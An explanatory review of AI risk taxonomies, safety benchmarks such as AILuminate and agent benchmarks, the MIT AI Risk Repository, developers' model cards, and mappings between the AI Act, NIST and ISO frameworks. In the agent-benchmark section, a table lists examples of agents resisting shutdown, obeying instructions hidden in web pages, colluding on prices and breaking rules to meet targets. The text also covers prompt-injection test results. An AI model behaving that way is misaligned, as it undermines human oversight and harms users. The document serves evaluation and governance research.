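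Version 1.0 has tests for all twelve of its categories: violent crimes, nonviolent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy, sexual content, and specialised advice, which covers health, finance, law and elections. Three suppliers wrote the 24,000 prompts. Each category has 1,000 for practice and 1,000 for a confidential official test. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who adds a pretext, such as being a safety researcher.

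To judge thousands of answers, MLCommons hired people to label a sample, with three raters per answer and a majority vote. It used the labels to train several evaluator models, whose outputs it combines. Ghosh and colleagues designed the evaluators mainly to avoid passing bad answers, so they wrongly fail many acceptable ones. MLCommons keeps the details secret because a developer who had the evaluator could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and earn a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

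The score S is the percentage of answers that violate the standard. A system earns "Excellent" if S is at most 0.1%. The other grades depend on the ratio

S* = S / S(reference)

where the reference is the worse score of the two best-performing small open models. A ratio of up to 0.5 earns "Very Good", one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", one from 1.5 to just under 3 earns "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". If the reference violates the standard in 2% of answers, a chatbot at 2.4% has a ratio of 1.2 and is "Good". If the small models later improve to 1%, the same chatbot has a ratio of 2.4 and drops to "Fair", though its behaviour has not changed.

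When grading medical advice, raters check whether an answer contains advice and whether it carries a disclaimer, but their instructions tell them not to judge accuracy. A chatbot can therefore pass after recommending ten times the right dose if it also suggests consulting a pharmacist, while one that gives the correct dose without a warning fails. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice. A good grade for specialised advice is thus no evidence that the doses are right, though the rule makes rating much easier because no doctor has to review the answers.

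Another weakness of the hazard-specific grades is that they count an unsafe answer under the category of the prompt, whatever the answer contains. If a prompt about defaming a politician leads the chatbot to explain how to commit fraud, the failure lowers the grade for defamation.

*The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024) observes that benchmark designers usually choose the harm categories first and then write or collect prompts to fit them. Any harm missing from the list therefore gets no prompts. The listed harms may also matter in one product and not in another. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false statements, which are a serious risk when someone asks for political information and perhaps a small one in creative writing. AILuminate allows for this only in part, because an organisation can leave out sexual content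 or specialised advice where they don't apply, but the other ten categories are fixed.

The current version of AILuminate is 1.4, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). The AILuminate standard now assesses whether an answer legitimises a harmful act and whether it enables one.

### Harms that one answer cannot show

AILuminate depends on a judge being able to tell whether a single answer is acceptable, which isn't possible for many harms in the older taxonomies. Ghosh and colleagues leave out environmental impact as "untestable", and MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the benchmark excludes bias because bias takes a longer context or repeated interactions to appear. For example, one chatbot story that calls a nurse "she" is unobjectionable, but the chatbot is stereotyping if it does so in 990 stories out of 1,000.

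Testers can detect some of these harms by comparing answers. In a pilot study for MLCommons, researchers write pairs of prompts that differ only in gender, such as one about a girl who likes ballet and one about a boy who does, and compare how positive the replies are. So far the pairs cover only binary gender stereotypes from English-speaking parts of American culture.

Test designers have repeatedly dropped the sixth of Weidinger and colleagues' areas, which includes job losses and electricity use. A model's answers would not reveal these harms. *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of questions that a responsible model should refuse, keeps the other five areas but drops the sixth, on the assumption that the models handle only text and cannot operate other software. *Safety Nudges* (2026), which develops warnings shown to users during chats, leaves out unequal access, job losses and environmental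 harm because a conversation generally cannot provide enough evidence of them.

Three annotators checked the remaining categories by applying the *Safety Nudges* taxonomy to 100 real conversations. They recorded 111 problems and labeled only four "other". This is good evidence that the categories fit the problems visible in a transcript, but not that they cover the harms of chatbots in general.

When a harm is left out at this stage, developers have no score to improve and buyers comparing chatbots have no figure to ask for. Peter Mattson of MLCommons was open about this choice in AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), where he described the aim as "AI product safety", meaning near-term hazards that come from users or affect them. That scope is sensible for a product test, but a government or hospital may mistake a single overall grade for a judgement on everything that could go wrong.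 Economists can study employment and engineers can meter data centres, but their figures are hard to divide among individual models, so they are unlikely to appear beside a chatbot's grade.

### From chatbots to agents

Taxonomies for chatbots barely covered several features of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine can hurt a child only if a parent acts on the answer, but an agent could send the wrong order to a pharmacy itself. Agents also read web pages and emails that may contain hidden instructions, keep records between sessions and work with other agents.

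*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent risks into ten categories and counts how many of 40 benchmarks have each as a main focus. Some benchmarks count under more than one category.

| Risk category | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple agents | Trading agents collude on prices | 9 |
| Memory and state | An attacker plants false records in an agent's memory | 7 |
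| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent sends confidential data to an outsider | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | An agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent emails the wrong person | 5 |
| Direct misuse | A user has an agent carry out a fraud | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | An agent breaks a rule to meet a performance target | 4 |
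| Environment | A household robot carries out a dangerous instruction | 3 |
| Robustness | An agent acts safely under one wording of a request but not another | 0 |

Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none was designed mainly to test it. This is a serious omission because unreliable behaviour can occur without an attacker and could affect any user. The counts are approximate because one author assigned the categories, with language models checking for discrepancies. The search ended in March 2026, so newer benchmarks may have started to fill the gap.

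The better-covered categories also have gaps. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give the agents a limited set of tools. The memory benchmarks concentrate on attacks, and none tests what happens when an agent runs short of working memory, summarises its earlier instructions and loses one such as "confirm before acting". The three environment benchmarks all concern robots in homes, although the category also includes harm to the online services that agents use.

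Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and used Kendall's W to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if there is no agreement. It was 0.10, no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and the safest on AgentDojo, which tests resistance to hidden instructions.

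Some disagreement is expected because refusing a malicious user and ignoring a malicious web page are different skills. The opposite results from two benchmarks for the same category are more worrying. Hidden instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in every AgentDojo case and in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases. InjecAgent was probably too easy for these models, since eleven of the twelve had attack success rates of 2% or less. A buyer who hears that an agent resists prompt injection therefore needs to know which test it passed.

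MLCommons is extending its work to agents, with more emphasis on reliability. MLCommons (2025) asked experts which evaluations they would need if they had to approve the launch of an agent that could place orders or issue refunds. Its draft principles, published in December 2025, group benchmarks by level of maturity (MLCommons, 2025). At the lowest level, a system "may be capable of solving the task", and at the next it must also be correct in usual circumstances. MLCommons plans to start with systems that are close to being sold and test more experimental agents later.

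## Risk repositories: how they are compiled and what they leave out

Risk repositories pool many taxonomies because a harm missing from one may appear in another. The MIT AI Risk Repository is the largest collection of risks that researchers have named. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland released it in August 2024 and has updated it three times since.

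### How the MIT repository was built

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched a database of academic literature and seven preprint servers for documents that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". Together with references, citations and early suggestions from experts, this produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue. One condition for stopping was 50 irrelevant records in a row. When they reached it, they had seen only three of the four papers they already knew to be essential, and the fourth was several thousand places further down the queue. They noticed this failure only because they already knew the paper. They switched to a different model, which put the missing paper among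 its first two suggestions. They never read 9,343 of the records.

Of the 43 documents that qualified at this stage, 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts. The team has since added 31 more from 122 recommendations, so experts and other contributors suggested 40 of the 74 documents now in the repository. A framework published after April 2024 can enter only if somebody recommends it.

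Slattery and colleagues included only documents in English that proposed their own broad classification of AI risks. They left out frameworks for one industry, one place or one kind of risk, so a taxonomy of errors in medical chatbots would not qualify. They advise people in specialised fields to consult such taxonomies separately.

Five researchers then copied every category and subcategory of risk into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and page number. If a document had a heading on privacy and a subheading on leaked data, both became entries. Many documents also describe the same risks, so the repository contains fewer distinct risks than its 1,725 entries.

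To classify the entries by harm, the team used best-fit framework synthesis, the same method it had used to revise Yampolskiy's grid of causes. It started with Weidinger and colleagues' six areas, but many entries did not fit them, especially those about unsafe or unreliable systems, attacks on AI systems, competition and weak governance. The final version has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Adapting an existing framework is quicker than inventing categories, but the starting framework influences the result, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge.

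One of three researchers coded each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary. The team assigned a domain to 1,506 entries. The other entries were too vague (for example, "damage to political and economic institutions") or did not describe a risk. The team lists coding each entry only once as a limitation, since coding every entry twice would have reduced errors.

### What the entries are about

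Slattery and colleagues also coded 1,480 entries by cause. They attributed 42% to AI systems and 38% to people. Intentional and unintentional risks made up 35% each. 13% of risks arose before deployment and 62% after it. In each classification, the rest were coded as "other".

The shares for the domains come from the April 2025 version, in which Slattery and colleagues had 1,612 entries from 65 documents.

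| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | False information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and manipulation | 16% | 71% |
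| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | Goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% | 75% |

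In the 2026 version, the average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest covers 20. A company that adopts any one framework will therefore miss some subdomains that other frameworks cover.

Each category's share of entries depends heavily on how finely authors divide their subject, so the shares should not be read as a ranking of dangers. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the first 43 frameworks supplied about 770 entries, an average of 18 each, while the nine added in April 2025 supplied about 600, an average of 67. A few very detailed documents can thus change the shares considerably. In the April 2025 version, lack of transparency and multi-agent risks each accounted for 3% of entries, although a third of the documents mentioned lack of transparency and only 5% mentioned multi-agent risks.

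The share of documents is a better measure of how widely authors share a concern, but it still measures attention rather than danger. Authors read and build on each other's lists, and the repository does not record how likely or severe any risk is. A developer who divided a testing budget by number of entries would spend more on toxic content (8%) than on cyberattacks and weapons (5%). Estimates of danger have to come from other sources, such as experts who rate the 24 subdomains. The counts are more useful for finding subjects that most authors leave out.

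### Checking laws and company policies against the list

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also uses the taxonomy to find out which risks governments write about. Its *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents from an archive kept by CSET, the Georgetown research centre. The current map is based on the archive as it stood in March 2026. An earlier version found that security, robustness, privacy and transparency were among the most covered subdomains, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human effort and concentration of power were among the least covered.

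The language model also ranked governance failure near the top, but the researchers discarded that result because the model had misapplied the category. It tended to overstate coverage in documents that used the language of governance, as most of these do. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes the pilot, which compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A fuller validation is still under way. Most of the archive consists of proposals from the US federal government, so the map is a rough guide to what American officials draft but a poor guide to what the law requires.

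In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) applied the same 24 subdomains to the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework for preparing for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It gave priority to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves.

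| What OpenAI's framework asks for | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation | Cyberattacks and weapons; governance failure; dangerous capabilities |
| Some research, without systematic evaluation | Competitive dynamics; goals in conflict with human ones; lack of robustness |
| Nothing, though OpenAI may evaluate them | The other 18 |

Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 subdomains. They also point out that the chief executive could bypass the evaluations the framework does request.

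The figure of 21 is a less serious criticism given that OpenAI presented the framework as one of several safety measures and selected risks that are severe, measurable, and sudden or irreversible. The framework's partial coverage of one subdomain is more revealing. The framework called for evaluations of cyberattacks and of chemical and biological weapons, but not of lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, which belong to the same subdomain. A tick beside "cyberattacks and weapons" would not show this omission.

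### What developers write about their own models

The frameworks in the MIT repository mostly discuss AI in general. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) instead collects the risks that developers report for particular models. It draws on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models along with model cards, short documents on what a model does and where it fails.

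In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Rao and colleagues searched them for sections on subjects such as risks, limitations, bias and misuse, and found that 64,116 cards, or 14%, had one. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left the template's request for details in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained anything substantial about risk. After the researchers removed exact copies, 2,672 cards with unique risk text remained.

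GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then extracted each risk as a short phrase. The researchers merged near-duplicates, partly by hand, which left 2,863 risks in the catalogue. Some are very specific, such as a bias "toward anime female characters", while others are about as general as the model making mistakes.

GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven MIT domains. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a domain if it came up at least twice. They tested the method on the MIT repository, where people had already assigned the domains, and GPT-4o matched the human labels in 83% of cases. Many of the disagreements involved risks that fit two domains. In a later manual review of the catalogue, the researchers judged fewer than 1% of the labels wrong. This was an easier test, since a reviewer checking an existing label only has to find it defensible.

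Rao and colleagues then compared the model cards, the MIT repository (which listed 967 risks at the time), and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on media reports.

| Domain | Developers' model cards | Researchers' frameworks | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% together with system safety | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
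| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers focus on what they can observe while building a model, such as biased outputs or poor results on long texts. Their column also reflects copying, because Rao and colleagues counted all 37,401 mentions of risk, including duplicates. If thousands of people adapt a popular model and reproduce its card, its warnings are counted again with each copy, even though nobody has reconsidered them. The other two sources also repeat risks, but a researcher who includes a familiar risk in a new framework has at least decided that it belongs there.

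### Do experts overlook fraud?

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook this area.

There is good evidence that developers document misuse poorly. All forms of misuse together make up only 4% of their mentions of risk, and the entries can be too vague to help. One model card for a video generator lists "outputs realistic faces" as a risk. A scammer could use that capability, but the entry omits who might deceive whom and what could prevent it.

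The evidence that researchers overlook these risks is weaker. In the April 2025 version of the MIT repository, 40% of documents mentioned fraud and manipulation. For misuse as a whole, the gap between researchers and incidents is only five percentage points, and part of it may come from the labelling, since people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. Where GPT-4o's labels for the repository differed from the human ones, GPT-4o most often chose "misuse" (32 risks) or "misinformation" (26), each about 3% of the repository at the time. If it labelled incidents in a similar way, that could explain some of the difference in both domains.

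A more basic problem with the comparison is that a list contains kinds of risk, while an incident database contains events. A list needs only one good entry for deepfake fraud, no matter how often criminals commit it, so even a perfect list would probably devote a smaller share of its entries to fraud than an incident database does. A better test, which most model cards fail, is whether the list includes the risk and describes it clearly enough to act on.

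The incident data may be skewed towards harms that attract news coverage. A fake video of a politician makes a better news story than an office worker who gradually stops checking figures, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media bias may affect their results. In an older version of its incident tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those from 2025. Fraud may have grown that quickly, or journalists may have become more interested in it. A surge in reported scams also reduces every other domain's share of incidents, even if harms such as discrimination continue at the same rate.

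For these reasons, incident data cannot rank risks any better than a count of mentions can. Even a biased selection of news can still show that a harm has happened, and therefore that a list is incomplete if it omits that harm. A lack of incidents is much weaker evidence, since news reports tend to miss slow and diffuse harm. Researchers who list socioeconomic and environmental harm far more often than it appears among the incidents are therefore not necessarily exaggerating it.

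### Risks with no entry

The clearest omissions are risks that are missing from a list entirely. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) looked for such risks in the workplace. They used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if AI agents took on or assisted with 2,078 tasks from a US government database of jobs. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own occupations at an average of 4.03 out of 5. The researchers added 222 real incidents and 11 failures from a test of agents, sorted everything into 15 categories, and looked for those categories in ten existing classifications, including AIR 2024, the MIT repository and Critch and Russell's decision tree.

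Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, and seven covered physical harm. None fully covered operational failures, such as a disrupted workflow, and eight left them out altogether. None fully covered strategic failures either, and seven left them out altogether. Only two fully covered erroneous actions, in which an agent misreads a situation or gives bad advice and somebody acts on it.

Some of these gaps are unsurprising. One of the ten classifications deals only with speech generators, and several are about harm to people, whereas operational and strategic failures mainly hurt the employer. The researchers also drew up their own categories before looking for them elsewhere, which favours their list. Erroneous actions are a more serious omission, because they can injure a patient or ruin a client. They were also the largest category, with 31% of the scenarios, but a language model wrote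 the scenarios, so this share doesn't estimate how often such errors occur at work. A second language model rated the scenarios' originality at only 1.80 out of 5, so this method may also miss risks that nobody has written about.

Harms outside English-speaking countries are harder to assess, and the number missed can't be estimated from the sources discussed here. Slattery and colleagues excluded documents in other languages because they lacked the resources to find and translate them. The December 2025 update added a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, but a report written in Bengali, for example on chatbots that give bad medical advice in that language, could not qualify. The job database used by La Malfa and colleagues is American, as are most of the documents in CSET's archive.

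*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 experts and practitioners, who judged that existing taxonomies probably overrepresent the views of AI developers and miss harms specific to particular communities. They also argued that safety discussions concentrate on users and neglect other people whom a system affects. For example, an asylum seeker may never use the translation tool that garbles their application, and so has little chance to notice or contest the error.

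### Risks that few sources mention

AI welfare, the possibility of wronging an AI system, has its own subdomain in the MIT repository but appears in only two of the 74 documents. The omission may reflect a disagreement about scope more than an oversight. Most definitions of harm cover people, property and the environment, so an author who doubts that AI systems can be sentient has no reason to include it. Slattery and colleagues think AI welfare deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in advanced systems.

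Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the documents. Most frameworks concentrate on language models, and examining models one at a time will not reveal collusion between them. The repository's rules may also contribute, since they exclude documents about a single category of risk. A new danger covered only in specialist work can therefore be missing until a general framework includes it. Test designers have responded faster, since multi-agent risks were the most common focus of the agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed.

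Researchers often discuss the gradual loss of skills, but it rarely appears in incident reports or developers' accounts of risk. About a third of the documents in the April 2025 version of the repository discuss overreliance, yet human-computer interaction as a whole accounts for only 2% of incidents and 0.6% of developers' mentions. Developers rarely observe the same user for months, and a gradual loss gives reporters no single event to cover. In the scenarios collected by La Malfa and colleagues, loss of skills was the second-largest category, at 21%. Nearly all of these cases involved agents that assist workers rather than replace them, and most concerned people who stop questioning what the agent produces. A person whom an employer keeps in charge as a safeguard may therefore stop checking the agent's work after a few years.

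### Risks lost inside a broad category

A risk can also be in a repository and still be hard to find. La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify 130 scenarios with three taxonomies, including an older version of MIT's with 23 subdomains. With the MIT taxonomy, they put 52% of the scenarios under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor classifying a case of wrongly prescribed medication said the MIT categories emphasised the technical failure rather than the danger to patients.

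Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. But a chatbot's developer could test how the model handles misspelt questions, tick "lack of capability or robustness", and never ask it about a child's dose of medicine. The developer would do better to read the database entries, which are more specific than the headings. In April 2025, that heading alone had well over a hundred entries.

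## Mapping one risk framework onto another

A company that has sorted its risks under one framework often has to report them under another. A bank's engineers may use NIST's list of generative AI risks while its lawyers work from the European Union's AI Act. To avoid classifying every risk twice, the bank can use a crosswalk, a table that links the entries of one framework to those of another. How far the bank can rely on a link depends on what its creator meant by it, and many crosswalks omit that information.

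### Five kinds of match

The *SKOS Reference* provides a vocabulary for stating what a link means. SKOS, the Simple Knowledge Organization System, is a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The first four examples below come from the taxonomy that Galdon Clavell and colleagues built for the auditing company Eticas, and the last is invented.

| Match | Meaning of a link from A to B | Example |
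|---|---|---|
| Exact | A and B are very probably interchangeable in a wide range of searches | A: leakage of personal data. B: "revealing personal information in output", in a taxonomy from IBM |
| Close | A and B are interchangeable in some searches | A: leakage of personal data. B: data privacy, in NIST's list |
| Broad | B is broader than A | A: worse outcomes for protected groups. B: harmful bias and homogenisation, in NIST's list |
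| Narrow | B is narrower than A | A: leakage of personal data. B: the AI Act's provision on attacks against confidentiality |
| Related | A and B are associated, but neither contains the other | A: wrong medicine doses. B: overreliance on chatbots |

"Broad" and "narrow" describe B, but it is easy to get this backwards. A developer who reversed the third example would think that testing for worse outcomes covers all of NIST's category, including homogenisation.

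These definitions are about searching. An auditor can infer from an exact match that someone who looks under one heading will usually want what is under the other, but not that a test accepted under one framework will satisfy the other.

### Why matches cannot be chained

If A is close to B and B is close to C, A may still be far from C, just as two towns can each lie ten kilometres from a third and be twenty kilometres apart. Under W3C rules, software must not infer a close match between A and C, to prevent "compound errors" when people combine several mappings.

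The Eticas entry for worse outcomes among protected groups shows how such an error could arise. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list it as a close match both to an impact assessment control in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to the article of the AI Act that bans social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. Both links are reasonable, since an assessment can reveal unequal outcomes and social scoring can cause them. But combining the links would make the impact assessment a close match for the ban. A company could then assess its social scoring system and believe it had complied with the article, although the system would still be illegal.

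Software may chain exact matches, so a wrong one can lead to further errors. Galdon Clavell and colleagues mark their entry for the leakage of personal data as an exact match to the privacy subdomain of the MIT repository. They also mark it as an exact match to a control in AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, that requires companies to prevent such leaks. A program following W3C's rules would conclude that the harm and the measure against it are equivalent, a mistake Galdon Clavell and colleagues say they try to avoid. They have since widened the entry to include confidential business information, so a match that was exact before may no longer be exact.

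### How people make and store mappings

Linking 18 frameworks directly to one another would take 153 crosswalks, one for each pair. Galdon Clavell and colleagues need only 18, because they link each framework to their own Eticas taxonomy. The drawback is that a link from the MIT repository to the AI Act then depends on two matches instead of one. The taxonomy is good for finding candidates for a direct link, but a person still has to compare the two entries themselves.

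Eticas auditors draw the links by hand and treat them as tentative. They sort the frameworks into three tiers:

- The compliance tier contains the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and other laws and standards against which an organisation can be assessed.
- The reference tier contains guidance, such as NIST's documents and the OECD's principles.
- The academic and vocabulary tier includes the MIT repository and AIR 2024.

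Users can see from the tiers that a link to a legal duty has different weight from a link to a research category. The coding of individual entries can also be cautious. Of the ten links for worse outcomes among protected groups, nine are close, one is broad and none is exact. Eticas sells audits, so it has an interest in presenting its taxonomy as a bridge between frameworks, but it publishes enough of the links for outsiders to check them.

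IBM has built a set of open-source tools for the same purpose, called Risk Atlas Nexus. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes them along with IBM's own risk taxonomy. The tools use an ontology, which formally defines the kinds of things in a field and how they can relate, and a knowledge graph, which stores individual entries and the links between them. A program can start from a risk in one taxonomy, find its counterparts in others, and retrieve actions that NIST recommends for addressing it.

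IBM stores the links in the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM) format. Each file has a block describing the whole set, followed by a table of the individual mappings, according to IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings*. Scripts then convert the files for use in the graph. The tool, now called AI Atlas Nexus, also covers the MIT repository, AIR 2024 and the AILuminate benchmark, according to IBM's *Concepts*.

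IBM's page on hallucination, its term for false or unfounded output, shows why the type of match matters. Under "Related Risks" it lists both NIST's "confabulation" and "overreliance" from OWASP, a software security organisation. Confabulation is nearly the same as hallucination, but overreliance is something users do. A developer who treated the two links alike might reduce false answers and assume users had also become more careful.

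In *Risk Atlas Nexus* (2026), Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues describe a system that estimates the risks of a planned use of AI and suggests countermeasures. A wrong link between frameworks could therefore lead a company to the wrong countermeasure. IBM also offers a way to generate mappings for a new list of risks, but Bagehorn and colleagues report no accuracy figure for them. The nearest evidence is the 83% agreement that Rao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and human labels for the seven MIT domains. Choosing among hundreds of entries and five types of match is harder, so automated mapping may well do worse.

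### Crosswalks without match types

NIST also publishes crosswalks for its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Other organisations made most of the crosswalks. According to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*, staff check that a submission represents the AI RMF accurately, links it to a free resource and contains no advertising. A listing does not mean that NIST endorses the other resource, or that either the resource or the AI RMF fully covers the other.

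The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001 comes from Microsoft. The version that NIST hosts lists clauses from the standard's final draft beside each item of the AI RMF, without classifying or explaining the matches. The item on retiring AI systems safely has a single counterpart, a clause on operating and monitoring them. Monitoring may help a company decide when to retire a system, but not how to do it. The document also contains clerical errors, such as giving clause B.3.2 the title "AI roles and responsibilities" in two places and "Management review inputs" in another.

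Other mappings raise similar doubts. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, links privacy threats to two AI RMF items, one about diverse expertise and one about security. The AI RMF has a separate item on privacy risk, which seems the obvious choice. There may be a reason for not using it, but none is included in the mapping.

### A vocabulary for the AI Act

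Golpayegani and colleagues built an ontology instead of linking existing lists. A company can use it to describe an AI system and its risks in terms drawn from the AI Act and ISO standards. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 classes, such as purpose, risk source and impact. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 classes that are more specific.

A program can use these descriptions to test whether a system falls into the Act's high-risk category, based on the system's domain, purpose and capability, who uses it and whom it affects. For instance, Golpayegani and colleagues modelled Uber's facial recognition check on drivers, who could lose their contracts after failing it twice in a row. They judged the system likely to be high-risk because it affected decisions about work.

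The mapping also required reconciling two definitions of risk. The Act defines risk much as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, whereas ISO's risk vocabulary defines it in terms of objectives. AIRO uses its own definition and distinguishes a "consequence", which affects objectives, from an "impact", which affects people, society or the environment. If Uber's system wrongly rejects a driver, Uber's loss of a worker is a consequence and the driver's loss of income is an impact.

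Golpayegani and colleagues tested the ontologies on only three cases, one of them invented. Reuse is better evidence that other people find them practical. Of 63 works the team analysed that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, and IBM used it in Risk Atlas Nexus. Reuse does not show that a program classifies systems correctly under the Act, since the ontologies depend on their makers' reading of the law. They also cover AI systems but not the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models.

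### Three instruments that resist mapping

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) argues that the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be fully mapped onto one another because they differ in three basic ways.

| | AI Act | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding law, with fines of up to 7% of global turnover | Voluntary guidance without certification | Voluntary standard with certification |
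| What it governs | AI systems, by intended purpose, and the organisations that supply or use them | The work of managing risk throughout a system's life | An organisation's processes for managing AI |
| Approach to risk | Puts systems into tiers, largely from lists of uses | Measures risk in context and repeats the measurement | Has the organisation assess its risks and, where the stakes are high, its systems' effects on people |

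Legal force is a serious obstacle, but legislators can change it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, one adopted to support the law, is presumed to comply. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not create this presumption. Golpayegani and colleagues report that the full list of harmonised standards was still unpublished in July 2026, and they consider ISO/IEC 42001 a strong candidate.

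Legal recognition of a framework can also be withdrawn. Colorado's 2024 AI law would have let companies base a legal defence on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, but the state replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped the provision. A company that relied on a crosswalk written in 2025 could therefore have expected protection it would not get, even if the crosswalk matched every clause correctly.

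The difference in what the instruments govern is harder to remove. An organisation can have good procedures and a bad model, or the reverse. Dhiman therefore expects many-to-many links, with one procedure supporting several legal duties and each duty requiring further evidence about a particular system.

The argument about risk is the weakest of the three. The Act uses lists to determine which systems carry the heaviest duties, but providers of those systems must then assess and manage the risks themselves. This work resembles what the AI RMF describes. A mapping can cover much of it, as long as nobody uses a favourable assessment to override a system's classification under the Act.

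### A credit-scoring system under all three

Suppose a bank in the EU develops a model to score loan applicants. The AI Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the model is high-risk however well it works. The bank then follows the AI RMF, measures the model's errors for different groups of applicants, and finds that little risk remains. An auditor later certifies the bank's management of AI under ISO/IEC 42001.

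All three verdicts can be correct, because the model can be high-risk in law and low-risk by measurement while the bank using it has sound procedures. Dhiman recommends recording the verdicts side by side. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the bank has the same legal duties whatever the measurement and certificate show. If the bank later found that the model refused reliable borrowers from one ethnic group, those refusals would be unfair despite the certificate.

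The bank can still avoid much duplicate work. The AI Act's rules on data, the AI RMF's item on fairness and the ISO standard's impact assessment all give the bank reasons to examine bias, so it can run one evaluation and file the results under all three. Dhiman suggests doing the same with model documentation and decision logs, using a single register that links each item to the relevant clauses.

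This is a good reason to think an incomplete mapping is still useful, although the size of the saving is unknown. Dhiman leaves measuring it to future research and relies partly on practitioners' guides. Shared evidence can also go out of date at different times for different purposes. ISO certificates typically last three years, with annual checks. If the bank replaces its model after one year, the certificate may remain valid, but the old bias evaluation is no longer evidence about the model in use.

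### What a user can infer from a mapping

If a mapping links the bank's bias evaluation to an article of the AI Act, the bank can infer that the article is worth reading and that the evaluation may help to meet it. The evaluation may not be sufficient, because even a correct link usually covers only part of what the article requires, and the bank's lawyers have to find out which part.

A missing link is also weak evidence that a framework leaves out a risk. In Galdon Clavell and colleagues' table of their public categories, agentic AI has no match in the MIT repository. But that category includes failures among interacting agents, and the MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for multi-agent risks, so the table probably omits a valid link.

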